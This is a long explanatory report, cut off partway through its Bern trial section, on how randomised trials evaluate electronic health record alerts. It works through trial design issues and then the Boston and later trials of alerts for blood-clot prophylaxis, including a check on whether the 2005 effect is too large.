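# Randomised trials of computerised clinical alerts: effects on safety, resource use and doctors' behaviour

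## What a clinical alert is and how a trial tests one

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient when they are deciding on care. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the system where a hospital or clinic keeps its notes, test results and prescriptions. An alert, the most familiar kind, is a message that the software sends automatically when a patient's record meets set conditions. Alerts warn of drug allergies, remind doctors about overdue vaccines, flag possible sepsis and recommend treatment for people at risk of a blood clot. Alerts are also frequent. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a count of 53,106 pop-ups a month among inpatients at one large academic health system.

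It is hard to find out whether alerts help patients because alerts act only through clinicians. An alert has to change what a clinician does, and that action then has to benefit the patient. Researchers test alerts in randomised trials, much as they test drugs, but a doctor who sees an alert for one patient can remember the advice and apply it to a patient in the control group, which is not a problem in drug trials.

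### From the record to the patient

Suppose a 72-year-old man is admitted to hospital with pneumonia. Illness and bed rest raise his risk of venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a deep vein or one that has travelled to the lungs. Prophylaxis (anticoagulant drugs, compression stockings or pneumatic boots) would lower that risk, but his doctor has not ordered any.

An alert meant to catch this omission uses his age, diagnoses, earlier clots and current orders. An event, such as the doctor signing the admission orders, starts the software. *Beyond the threshold*, which borrows a taxonomy from Wright and colleagues, calls this event a "trigger". The software then applies a rule, such as adding up points for each risk factor, or a statistical model that estimates a probability. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes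 a statistical model that estimates the risk of autoimmune disease in people with a positive antibody test. Neither a rule nor a model can be more accurate than the record it uses. One clinician told Khan and Schnipper that colleagues had long ago entered the itching that opioids cause as an allergy, so every new opioid order set off an allergy warning.

The next step is to set a threshold, the score above which the message appears. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition, software that picks out 90% of them and correctly passes over 90% of everyone else will fire for 18 patients who have the condition and 98 who do not. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. At the Boston hospital where Khan and Schnipper did their interviews, members of the committees that approve alerts described a strong pull towards over-alerting, out of fear that someone would miss a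 case.

The doctor may or may not read the message. She then either accepts its advice or overrides it, which means closing the alert without doing what it recommends. Accepting usually opens an order. The doctor still has to sign it, a nurse or pharmacist has to act on it, and the patient has to get the treatment. The process fails for some patients at each step. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert, describes a patient who found losartan on their medication list and wrote in to say they had never taken it. The doctor had ordered it at the last visit, apparently because of a misunderstanding. A trial that counted only orders could have counted this one as a success.

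### How hard an alert pushes

A passive alert is an icon or flag that the clinician has to notice and open. An interruptive alert is one that the clinician must deal with before continuing work, if only by clicking it away. A hard stop is an interruptive alert that blocks an action or requires a stated reason before work can continue. Definitions of a hard stop vary, however. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* calls an alert that requires a reason a "soft stop", while *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* reserves "hard stop" for alerts that forbid the order or require something as substantial as a call to a pharmacist. The label in a trial's title is therefore a poor guide to what doctors faced. The difference may matter a good deal, and *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation*, a trial protocol, plans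 to measure it by comparing no messages, messages that general practitioners can ignore freely, and messages that they can ignore only with a justification.

Other tools influence clinicians' decisions without issuing a warning. A pre-filled order has a box already ticked or a quantity already entered, and the clinician has to act to change it. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions, some health systems set the default at the equivalent of three, five or seven days' supply, according to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*. A gentler approach is to display a probability and recommend nothing. For example, the software might show an emergency doctor the pretest probability of a heart attack (the chance that the patient is having one, estimated before the test under consideration). An override rate is meaningless for such a tool because it gives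 no advice to override.

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians pay less attention and respond less to alerts because they get too many, or too many that do not matter. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguished two explanations. One is overload, in which doctors get too many messages to sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, in which doctors respond less to the same alert as it is repeated over months. In the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, whereas acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline steadily over time. These results favour overload, although the researchers only observed clinicians and did not vary the number of alerts.

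Override rates are a crude measure of alert fatigue, partly because many overrides are correct. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) also reports interviews with 20 Australian junior doctors, some of whom found certain alerts useful even though they dismissed them quickly, because the message had prompted a thought. A new alert could add to fatigue and so weaken doctors' responses to all the other alerts, and a trial that measures only the new alert's own target will not detect this.

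### Why randomise, and whom

The easiest way to evaluate an alert is to switch it on and compare the months before with the months after. Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, regard this as weaker than a randomised test, since patient numbers, staffing and the season change too. One of their alerts was for flu vaccination, which is seasonal. It is worse to compare patients whose doctors followed the alert with patients whose doctors overrode it, because doctors have reasons for overriding. For example, the patient may be bleeding, dying or about to go home.

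Randomisation removes these problems by letting chance decide where the alert appears. Torgerson (2001) explains in *Contamination in trials* that successful randomisation balances the groups on both known and unknown factors. Researchers must still choose whom or what to randomise, and in alert trials few choices matter more to how far a reader can trust the result.

Randomising patients is statistically the best option and technically easy. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, a hospital trial of an alert about fluid restriction, used the electronic record for screening, consent and randomisation. The software can apply its rule to every patient, show the message for half of them and silently log the rest. But one doctor treats patients from both halves. If she sees the clot alert on Monday, she may well order prophylaxis on Tuesday for a control patient whose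 record shows no alert. This effect on control patients is called contamination, and it makes the alert look less effective than it is. Doctors may also find it confusing to get advice for one patient and none for a similar one. *Effect of a Computer-Based Decision Support Intervention on Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening* randomised clinics instead for this reason.

If the trial randomises doctors, each doctor always sees the alert or never does. The alert can still influence doctors in the control group, because they talk to colleagues who see it and share patients with them. The stroke-prevention protocol randomises small groups of general practitioners who treat the same patients, because if single practitioners were randomised, a control doctor would read notes by a colleague who had received the messages. *The BETTER WISE protocol*, for a Canadian trial of cancer and chronic disease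 screening, accepts this contamination between doctors at one site as a low risk, and notes that it would bias the result towards finding no effect. Contamination is likely to be greater on a hospital ward, where several doctors may write orders for one patient in a single day.

Randomising whole clinics closes off most of these routes, except through staff or patients who use more than one site. Randomising hospitals closes off nearly all of them, but trials include few hospitals, and hospitals differ in many ways unrelated to the alert.

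A trial that randomises groups, such as doctors' patients, clinics or hospitals, is a cluster randomised trial. In *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, Hemming and Taljaard (2023) advise randomising at the lowest level possible without undue contamination, and using at least eight clusters, four in each arm. The minimum follows from the number of ways clusters can be assigned. Four hospitals can be assigned to two arms of two in only six ways, so chance alone would produce the most lopsided result, in one direction or the other, one time in three. Eight clusters can be assigned in 70 ways, which reduces that probability to 2 in 70, or just under 3%, below the customary 5% limit.

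Randomising a small number of clusters also leaves the groups unequal at the start. When Austrian and colleagues assigned clinics to three versions of a tobacco alert, doctors in one group had been accepting the old version 26% of the time, compared with 21% in the other two.

Cluster trials can also be biased by how patients are recruited. If staff identify eligible patients after they know which group their clinic is in, the two groups may end up with different kinds of patient. Torgerson cites a diabetes trial in which the intervention practices identified about 25% more eligible patients than the control practices did, although their patient lists were slightly shorter. Hemming and Taljaard consider this more dangerous than contamination, because contamination biases the result in a known direction, while biased recruitment can bias it in either direction. A good way to guard against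 this in an alert trial is to run the same rule silently in the control clinics and let it select the patients in both groups.

### What clustering costs

Patients of one doctor, or one hospital, tend to resemble each other, partly because similar people choose the same doctor and partly because they get the same style of care. The second patient from a clinic therefore adds less information than the first. The intracluster correlation coefficient, or ICC, measures this similarity. It is the variation between clusters divided by the total variation, so it runs from 0 (patients in a cluster are no more alike than strangers) to 1 (they are all identical). The loss of information follows from a short formula:

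design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients in each cluster. Dividing the total number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients they are worth. For 1,000 patients:

| Arrangement | Design effect at ICC 0.05 | Worth at ICC 0.05 | Worth at ICC 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients randomised singly | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 practices of 10 | 1.45 | about 690 | about 917 |
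| 20 clinics of 50 | 3.45 | about 290 | about 671 |
| 4 hospitals of 250 | 13.45 | about 74 | about 287 |

Recruiting more patients in the same four hospitals barely helps. At an ICC of 0.05, four hospitals can never provide more information than 80 independent patients would (the number of clusters divided by the ICC). Adding clusters helps more. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) works through a trial with four doctors and 32 patients each, at an ICC of 0.017. The trial's planners thought they had an 80% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, but the chance was 61%. To reach 80%, they would have needed almost 320 patients with four doctors, or 160 with sixteen.

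An ICC of 0.05 is fairly high for primary care. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research to inform study design* (2004) gives a median of 0.010 across 1,039 variables from 31 studies. But according to Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website on trial methods, correlation can be substantial when the outcome is a measure of compliance, and many alert trials measure whether doctors comply with advice.

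All this makes contamination look less serious. If a share c of control patients in effect receives the intervention, the observed difference between the groups shrinks to (1 − c) of its true size, and the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − c)² to compensate. Contamination of 30% doubles the required sample, and Torgerson puts the point at which cluster trials begin to need fewer patients at roughly that level. Randomising clusters of 50 with an ICC of only 0.02 also requires about twice as many patients. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that typically about one in eight control participants in mental health trials received the active treatment, which would call for a sample about 31% larger. Therapy differs from computerised alerts, so this figure is a loose guide at best. A larger sample also restores only the chance of detecting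 an effect, because the estimate of the effect remains too small.

### Switching clusters over in turn

In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster starts without the tool and switches to it at a randomly assigned time. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard, 2019) illustrates the design with ten clusters in five sequences. Hospital managers like the design because every site eventually gets the software and technical staff can install it at a few sites at a time. Researchers can also compare each hospital's results with its own earlier ones.

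The weak point of a stepped wedge trial is that patients treated with the alert come, on average, later than patients treated without it, so a new guideline or an epidemic partway through can be mistaken for an effect of the software. *Reporting of stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2018) says the analysis should adjust for time in every such trial. It also describes transition periods, which are gaps after each switch in which staff get used to the tool. Without a transition period, the difficulties staff have in the first weeks count against the tool in the results.

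### Which patients count, and which outcomes

Doctors will not use the tool for every eligible patient. The share for whom they do use it, called adoption, is often far below 100%. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned, even if their doctor never opened the alert. Dropping those patients would bring back the problem that randomisation solved, because doctors choose when to use a tool. *Closing the Gap in VTE Prophylaxis* (Sonderman and Wells, 2023), an editorial on a clot-prevention tool, insists on data from all eligible inpatients because a hospital that buys the software will also have patients for whom nobody uses it.

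Readers still need to know whether an alert failed because its recommendation was bad or because doctors ignored it. *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes, among the items to report, the numbers of participants who were assigned, received the intended intervention and entered the analysis. Statisticians can also estimate the effect among patients whose doctors acted differently because of the assignment. If adoption is 50% and the whole group gains 2 percentage points, those patients gained 4, provided that assignment to the alert had no effect on the rest. That assumption may not hold, because doctors may learn from an alert and apply the lesson elsewhere.

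A trial can measure process outcomes, which are what clinicians did, such as prescribing a drug or ordering a test, and patient outcomes, which are what happened to the patient, such as a clot, a heart attack or death. A large change in a process outcome can produce only a small change in a patient outcome. Sonderman and Wells put the reduction in clots from preventive drugs at about 30%. Suppose that 3% of untreated patients would get a clot, and that an alert raises the share of patients on these drugs from 40% to 60%. The clot rate would then fall from 2.64% to 2.46%.

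The absolute risk reduction is the difference between those two rates, 0.18 percentage points. The relative reduction is about 7%, which sounds larger but is less informative, because 7% of a rare event is very little. The number needed to treat is one divided by the absolute reduction, so hospitals would have to run the alert for about 556 patients to prevent one clot. A trial that randomised patients independently would need fewer than 100 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in prescribing, but about 120,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the change in clots.

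## The 2005 Boston alert for blood-clot prevention and its follow-up trials

In 2001 it was unclear whether computer reminders could change what doctors did on hospital wards. They had worked in outpatient clinics, but reminders for 22 kinds of preventive care had no effect in an earlier hospital trial by Overhage and colleagues, according to the systematic review *Computerized clinical decision support systems for primary preventive care*. In *A computerized reminder system to increase the use of preventive care*, Dexter, Perkins and colleagues (2001) tested hospital reminders for four treatments: heparin (an anticoagulant) to prevent clots, aspirin at discharge, and vaccines against flu and pneumococcal disease.

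Their software checked the records of all 6,371 patients admitted to a general medicine service over 18 months and found that 3,416 (53.6%) qualified for at least one treatment that the admitting doctor had not ordered. Doctors in the intervention group saw the reminders while entering orders. Tsaftaridis, Goldin and Spyropoulos (2024), in *System-Wide Thromboprophylaxis Interventions for Hospitalized Patients at Risk of Venous Thromboembolism*, report that each reminder came with an explanation and an order already written, which the doctor accepted or rejected. The designers used high-contrast colours and disabled the escape key.

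This time, doctors who saw the reminders ordered heparin for 32.2% of eligible patients, compared with 18.9% in the control group. The corresponding figures were 36.4% and 27.6% for aspirin, 51.4% and 1.0% for flu vaccination, and 35.8% and 0.8% for pneumococcal vaccination. The reminders may have affected vaccine orders more than heparin orders because hospital doctors seldom thought about vaccines but had often considered heparin and decided against it. Dexter and colleagues counted orders rather than clots, so their trial did not show whether patients were any better off.

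### How the Boston alert worked

Kucher, Koo and colleagues (2005), in *Electronic alerts to prevent venous thromboembolism among hospitalized patients*, did count clots. They worked at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where they wrote a program that gave each inpatient points for eight risk factors. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Multi-Center Human Alert Trial to Prevent DVT and PE*, the registry entry for a later trial with the same rule, lists them:

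| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Active cancer | 3 |
| Earlier venous thromboembolism | 3 |
| Hypercoagulability (an abnormal tendency to form clots) | 3 |
| Major surgery, lasting over 60 minutes | 2 |
| Age over 70 | 1 |
| Obesity (body mass index above 29) | 1 |
| Bed rest not related to surgery | 1 |
| Hormone replacement therapy or oral contraceptives | 1 |

Other accounts of the rule differ slightly. For example, *A comprehensive review of venous thromboembolism risk assessment models* gives the age limit as 75.

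A patient with 4 points or more counted as high-risk. Anyone with cancer, an earlier clot or hypercoagulability needed only one other factor to qualify, while a surgical patient with none of those three needed two of the one-point factors. The 72-year-old with pneumonia from the previous section would have scored 2, for his age and his bed rest, and his doctor would have received no alert. If he had also had an earlier clot, he would have scored 5.

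The program rescored patients every day. When a patient reached 4 points, it searched the current orders for prophylaxis and enrolled the patient in the trial if it found none. It assigned patients by medical record number, 1,255 to the alert group and 1,251 to the control group. This method is not random, and anyone who knows the rule can predict the assignment. That probably did little harm here, because the program enrolled every eligible patient automatically, so nobody could steer a particular patient into one group.

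The doctor responsible for a patient in the alert group, usually an intern or resident (a doctor in training), received a single message saying that the patient was at high risk and had no prophylaxis, with a link to the hospital's guidelines. The doctor had to acknowledge the message and could then order prophylaxis on the same screen or decline without giving a reason, so the alert was interruptive but not a hard stop. Doctors of control patients received no message and did not know that researchers were following those patients, according to a summary in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

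### What happened to prophylaxis and to clots

Doctors ordered some form of prophylaxis for 421 of the 1,255 patients in the alert group (33.5%) and 182 of the 1,251 in the control group (14.5%). Orders for drugs rose from 13.0% to 23.6%, and orders for stockings or boots from 1.5% to 10.0%. Doctors still declined the advice for two out of three patients. Samuel Goldhaber, who designed the study, told Today's Hospitalist (*What hospitalists can learn from a computer-based alert to prevent inpatient DVT*, 2005) that he had not expected so much of the increase to come from mechanical devices. Almost 83% of the patients in the trial were medical rather than surgical, and Goldhaber thought surgeons were already doing well.

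Within 90 days, 61 patients in the alert group (4.9%) and 103 in the control group (8.2%) had a clot that caused symptoms and was confirmed by a scan. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which clots appeared in the two groups over time, was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.81), meaning the rate was 41% lower in the alert group. According to an editorial published with the trial, hospitals would prevent one clot for every 30 patients whose doctors they alerted. Clots in the lungs fell by 60% and clots in the large upper veins of the leg by 53%, MDedge reported from a conference where Kucher presented the results.

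Major bleeding affected 1.5% of patients in each group, and 22% of each group died within 90 days. The equal bleeding rates are only weak evidence that the alert did not increase bleeding. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis in mental healthcare* cites an odds ratio of 1.28 for major bleeding among non-surgical patients on preventive heparin. If that is right, putting an extra 10.6% of patients on drugs would cause about 0.5 additional major bleeds among 1,255 people, which no trial of this size could detect. The death rate shows how ill these patients were, and with hundreds of deaths from other causes, a modest reduction in fatal lung clots could easily have gone undetected.

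### Is the effect too large?

A 41% reduction is surprising when two-thirds of the doctors declined the advice, but the published counts allow a rough check. Doctors ordered prophylaxis for 421 patients in the alert group, compared with about 183 expected at the control group's rate, so the alert led to treatment for about 238 more patients. The alert group had 61 clots, about 42 fewer than the 103 or so expected at the control group's rate.

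If prophylaxis explains the whole fall in clots, it must have prevented all 42 among the 238 extra patients who received it, cutting their risk by nearly 18 percentage points. But the average risk in the control group was only 8.2%. At that risk, 238 patients would have had about 20 clots, so even perfect prophylaxis would account for less than half of the fall.

Prophylaxis also prevents only some clots. If it reduces them by about 30%, the figure Sonderman and Wells use, treating 238 average patients would prevent about 6. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis in mental healthcare* estimates a larger effect on leg clots in non-surgical patients, a relative risk of 0.47, though the confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 1.00. At that relative risk, treatment would prevent about 10. The true figure could be lower than either estimate, because the Boston trial counted only clots with symptoms.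 *Pharmacologic Thromboprophylaxis in Medical Inpatients*, a 2026 network meta-analysis, notes that many drug trials counted symptomless clots found only by scans. It cites an earlier meta-analysis, by Eck and colleagues, in which ordinary heparin did not significantly reduce clots with symptoms.

One possible explanation is that doctors accepted the alert for the patients who needed it most. We can estimate from the counts how selective they would have had to be. Among alerted patients whose doctors ordered nothing, 41 of 834 (4.9%) had a clot. If the alert made no difference to those patients, similar patients in the control group should have had about the same rate. The control group had 91 clots among its 1,069 patients without prophylaxis. (The breakdown omits one of the group's 103 clots.) About 41 of those 91 would have been in patients whose doctors would have declined an alert, leaving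 50 among the 238 or so whose doctors would have accepted one, a risk of 21%. The same subtraction in the alert group leaves about 9 clots among the patients whose doctors accepted because of the alert, a risk of roughly 4%.

So the doctors would have had to pick out, from patients the program had already labelled high-risk, a group with four times the risk of the rest. Stockings and heparin would then have had to prevent about four in five of that group's clots. Some selection of this kind is likely, because doctors know things that a point score misses, but there is no sign of it in the control group. Among the 182 control patients who got prophylaxis without any alert, 11 had a clot (6.0%). If prophylaxis prevents 30% of clots, their risk beforehand was about 8.6%, close to the average, although a figure based on 11 clots is imprecise. MDedge also reported that the benefit was about the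 same in patients with and without cancer, and with and without an earlier clot. It would probably have differed between these groups if it were concentrated in the patients at most obvious risk.

Alerted doctors may also have done something other than order prophylaxis. Among patients who received no prophylaxis, 4.9% had clots in the alert group, against 8.5% in the control group. Goldhaber called this a halo effect and suggested that doctors might have got these patients out of bed sooner or sent them home earlier, but added, "I don't know exactly what happened." This comparison is not randomised, because the alert had already moved some patients, possibly those at higher risk, out of the untreated group. If the whole difference came from measures such as getting patients up earlier, those measures would have prevented 42% of clots, more than the usual estimate for drugs. An effect that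 large is hard to believe, although a smaller one is possible.

Uneven testing could also have distorted the count. The researchers counted only the clots that doctors found, rather than scanning everyone, and a doctor who knows that a patient has had no heparin may be quicker to order a scan for a swollen leg. Some clots in treated patients would then have gone unnoticed. But this bias, like prophylaxis itself, could have lowered the count only among the 238 extra patients treated, who at average risk would have had about 20 clots. To explain a larger difference, alerted doctors would also have had to order fewer scans for their untreated patients, but a warning about clots seems more likely to make doctors look for them.

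The remaining explanation is chance, but chance alone is unlikely to account for the result. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in clot rates runs from about 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points, or 18 to 67 fewer clots in a group of this size. Perfect prophylaxis in average patients could just achieve the lower figure, but that is still about two to three times what real prophylaxis should achieve. Most plausibly, the alert had a real but smaller benefit, doctors chose whom to treat somewhat better than at random, and luck enlarged the result. A hospital installing the same alert therefore could not count on a 41% reduction in clots.

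Contamination does not explain why the benefit per extra patient treated was so large. The same 120 doctors treated patients in both groups, so the alerts may have affected the care of control patients too, a problem that Kucher and colleagues acknowledged, according to a second commentary in The Hospitalist. But contamination would have narrowed the gaps in prophylaxis and in clots by about the same proportion, leaving the benefit per extra patient treated just as large. If contamination was serious, the alert's full effect was greater than 41%, which is even harder to explain by prophylaxis. Within three months, the journal printed a letter about the trial by White, Keenan and Kaboli (2005), *Electronic alerts to prevent venous thromboembolism*.

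### An alert that asks three times

The hospital's next version put more pressure on doctors who declined. According to Mass General Brigham's registry entry, *3 Screen Electronic Alert*, the first screen prompted the doctor to order prophylaxis, much as before. If the doctor declined, the alert prompted them for a reason and offered an up-to-date list of drugs, with doses adjusted for kidney function. The computer then ordered compression stockings unless the doctor unticked the order. In this report's terms, the alert had become a hard stop with a pre-filled order at the end.

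Fiumara, Piovella and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-screen electronic alerts to augment venous thromboembolism prophylaxis*, reported on 880 patients. For 455 of them, the doctor declined to order prophylaxis on the first screen and then saw the other two. Doctors went on to order it for 58.4% of these patients. If the doctors of the other 425 patients all accepted on the first screen, as the design implies, about 79% of all patients received an order, compared with 33.5% in the 2005 trial. Some of the late orders may have been for stockings that a doctor failed to untick, rather than the result of a change of mind.

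This study was not randomised. The doctors' own answers determined whether patients fell into the one-screen or three-screen group, so the study compared patients whose doctors agreed at once with patients whose doctors at first refused. Clots occurred in 2.8% of the one-screen patients and 2.2% of the three-screen patients (p = 0.55). About 2.5% of all 880 patients had a clot, roughly half the rate among alerted patients in 2005. Without a control group, there is no way to tell whether the extra screens lowered the rate. The study also included patients at "moderate to high" risk, who may have been less likely to get clots in the first place.

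### Staff in place of software

Goldhaber had told Today's Hospitalist that hospitals could do this without a computer, by having a nurse go round the wards, add up the points and page the doctor. He and his colleagues later tested nearly the same method in 25 hospitals, which also showed whether the Boston result would hold elsewhere (Piazza and colleagues, 2009, *Physician alerts to prevent symptomatic venous thromboembolism in hospitalized patients*). Staff screened patients using the same eight factors and threshold as in Boston, then opened an envelope marked "ALERT" or "NO ALERT". For alert patients, a staff member told the attending physician (the senior doctor responsible) that the patient was at high risk, was getting no prophylaxis and ought to have it.

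In the alert group, 46.0% of 1,238 patients received prophylaxis, compared with 20.6% of 1,255 controls. The personal approach therefore increased prophylaxis by 25 percentage points, compared with 19 for the computer alert. Clots occurred in 2.7% of the alert group and 3.4% of the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.79, but the confidence interval of 0.50 to 1.25 is compatible with anything from a halving of the clot rate to a 25% increase. Rates of major bleeding within 30 days were similar, at 2.1% and 2.3%.

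The data do not establish the abstract's conclusion that alerting doctors in this way "leads to a reduction" in clots, but they are consistent with the 2005 result, since 0.59 lies inside the interval. Clots were much rarer than in Boston (3.4% of the control group had one, against 8.2% in the earlier trial), so a trial of this size had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a reduction as large as 41%, and much less chance of detecting a smaller, realistic one.

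In their 2024 review, Tsaftaridis and colleagues seem to have confused this trial with a before-and-after study by Umscheid and colleagues. They write that the trial raised appropriate prophylaxis from 27.1% to 51.9% across study periods, but the trial had no such periods, and they give the same figures for the Umscheid study a few paragraphs later.

### Alerts before patients go home

The risk of a clot continues after discharge, and some patients spend more time in bed at home than on the ward. In *Randomized trial of physician alerts for thromboprophylaxis after discharge*, Piazza, Anderson and colleagues (2013) therefore moved the alert to the last 48 hours of the hospital stay. Between April 2009 and January 2010, staff at 18 sites scored medical patients for clot risk if they were about to leave without prophylaxis, and a computer randomised 2,513 of them. In the alert group, a staff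 member paged or called the doctor and suggested adding prophylaxis to the discharge orders.

Doctors again responded, and the proportion of patients who went home with prophylaxis rose from 9.7% to 22.0%. But 4.5% of the alert group had a clot within 90 days, compared with 4.0% of the control group (hazard ratio 1.12, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.69). This interval is compatible with a moderate benefit or a considerable harm, but not with the 41% reduction found in 2005. The table below compares the three randomised trials. Its last row divides the change in clots by the change in prophylaxis, as in the check on the Boston trial.

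| | Computer alert, 2005 | Staff alert, 2009 | Staff alert before discharge, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,506 | 2,493 | 2,513 |
| Prophylaxis, alert against control | 33.5% against 14.5% | 46.0% against 20.6% | 22.0% against 9.7% |
| Clots at 90 days, alert against control | 4.9% against 8.2% | 2.7% against 3.4% | 4.5% against 4.0% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 0.59 (0.43 to 0.81) | 0.79 (0.50 to 1.25) | 1.12 (0.74 to 1.69) |
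| Major bleeding, alert against control | 1.5% against 1.5% | 2.1% against 2.3% | 1.2% against 1.2% |
| Change in clot risk per extra patient treated | down 18 points | down 3 points | up 4 points |

Results in the bottom row vary widely because clots were few and only a minority of patients in each trial received treatment because of the alert, so a few more or fewer clots would change a trial's result substantially. The alerts changed what doctors did in all three trials, but only the earliest, in a single hospital, found a clear effect on clots. *A comprehensive review of venous thromboembolism risk assessment models* also mentions a follow-up in which clots halved while an alert of this kind remained in use, but that study was observational and cannot settle the disagreement between the randomised trials.

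The 2005 result led researchers to expect a large effect in the discharge trial. According to its registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Discharge ALERT*, they chose the number of patients by assuming that 7% of the control group would have a clot and that the alert would reduce the odds by 41%, as in Boston. But if drugs prevent about 30% of clots, even an alert that persuaded doctors to treat every patient would not achieve that reduction. Given the prophylaxis rates and control-group clot rate that the trial recorded, a 30% drug effect would have lowered the overall clot rate from 4.0% to about 3.85%. A trial would need more than 250,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

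Much larger trials could help with this difficulty, and so could better targeting. The Boston score counts risk factors for clots but not for bleeding. Tsaftaridis and colleagues note that the staff-delivered alerts did not assess bleeding risk either, so some of the doctors who declined were probably right. Parks and Fang (2026), in *Right-Sizing Thromboprophylaxis in Medical Inpatients*, argue that clots are now rare enough in hospitals, and bleeding still serious enough, that the main question is which patients benefit enough to justify treatment. Designers of later tools have tried to identify these patients with validated risk scores.

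## Risk-score tools for blood-clot prevention in adult inpatients

The Boston alerts encouraged doctors to use more prophylaxis, never less, but by the 2010s many American hospitals were overusing it. From 2010 a national quality measure required hospitals to assess clot risk and give prophylaxis to everyone except low-risk patients. Rothberg, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) write in *Patient-centered approach to reducing harm from VTE*, a report to the American agency that funded their research, that many hospitals chose to treat nearly everybody because low-risk patients are hard to identify. Gunaratne, Schulte and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Risk Assessment Model for Venous Thromboembolism*, cite a hospital where doctors gave preventive drugs to 87% of low-risk medical patients, and a survey of 52 Michigan hospitals in which overuse was three times as common as underuse.

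Low-risk patients benefit very little from the injections. *Prophylactic vs. Intermediate Tinzaparin Dosage* gives figures from a study of 1,478 medical inpatients. Among those at low risk, 0.6% of patients with adequate prophylaxis and 0.8% of patients without it had a clot with symptoms, or died of one, within 90 days. This small difference does not come from a randomised comparison. The injections also take nurses' time and can cause discomfort, bleeding and, occasionally, heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction in which the platelet count falls.

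Rothberg and colleagues built a decision model to estimate how the value of preventive drugs depends on a patient's risk of a clot. For a 66-year-old with a 1.4% risk, the drugs cost about $44,000 for each quality-adjusted life year gained (a year of life, counted as less if spent in ill health). Below a risk of about 0.85%, the cost per quality-adjusted life year exceeded $100,000, and below 0.2% the drugs did more harm than good. Life expectancy mattered a lot, because the benefits of avoiding a clot accrue over decades while the drugs' harms are immediate.

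Researchers therefore began to measure appropriate prophylaxis, which broadly means that high-risk patients get it and low-risk patients do not. Who counts as high-risk depends heavily on the score used. When Rothberg and colleagues applied two scores to the same Cleveland Clinic patients, their own model rated about a quarter as high-risk, while the Padua score, an older Italian points system, rated about three-quarters as high-risk. If a hospital gave prophylaxis to all of these patients, about 25% of its decisions would be appropriate by the first score and about 75% by the second. *Risk Assessment Models for Venous Thromboembolism in Medical Inpatients* also reports that some existing scores miss too many of the patients who go on to have clots, and some need a large number of variables.

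### Adding up a score

IMPROVE-DD is a points score for medical inpatients. "DD" stands for D-dimer, a fragment that clots release as they break down, which a blood test can measure. MDedge's *EHR-based thromboembolism risk tool boosted prophylaxis* (2022) lists the points. The last column applies them to the 72-year-old with pneumonia from the first section, assuming his D-dimer is three times the upper limit of normal.

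| Risk factor | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier venous thromboembolism | 3 | 0 |
| Known thrombophilia (a tendency to form clots) | 2 | 0 |
| Paralysis of the legs | 2 | 0 |
| Current cancer | 2 | 0 |
| D-dimer more than twice the upper limit of normal | 2 | 2 |
| Immobile for at least 7 days | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| In intensive or coronary care | 1 | 0 |
| Age over 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 3 or 4 |

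A total of 0 or 1 means low risk, 2 or 3 intermediate risk, and 4 or more high risk. This man's point for lying still for a week is uncertain, because few people with pneumonia do so. Without that point he scores 3, which calls for prophylaxis in hospital. The point would raise his score to 4, and the advice would then extend to anticoagulants after he goes home. If his D-dimer were normal, he would be at low risk without the point and intermediate risk with it.

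The largest trial of this score enrolled only people over 60, and the investigators treated every patient as having been immobile, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Universal EHRs Clinical Decision Support for Thromboprophylaxis*. Everyone therefore started with 2 points, so the trial had no low-risk patients who could be spared injections. In this trial, "appropriate" meant more prophylaxis, much as it had in Boston.

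### Bern: an alert that doctors left unanswered

Nils Kucher, who led the 2005 Boston trial, later helped test a more elaborate alert at the University Hospital in Bern (Spirk, Stuck and colleagues, 2017, *Electronic alert system for improving appropriate thromboprophylaxis in hospitalized medical patients*). According to Tsaftaridis and colleagues, the software waited until 24 hours after admission, then prompted the doctor to check whether the patient was on anticoagulants or had a reason to be. If not, it opened a Geneva score calculator with a few items, such as age, already filled in, and the doctor completed the rest. A score of 3 or more produced a recommendation adjusted for kidney function and bleeding risk. If the doctor dismissed the alert, it reappeared up to three times.

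The trial randomised 1,593 patients individually. Doctors gave appropriate prophylaxis to two-thirds of each group: 536 of 804 patients in the alert group and 526 of 789 in the control group. The sampling error is a little under 5 percentage points either way, so a large benefit is unlikely.

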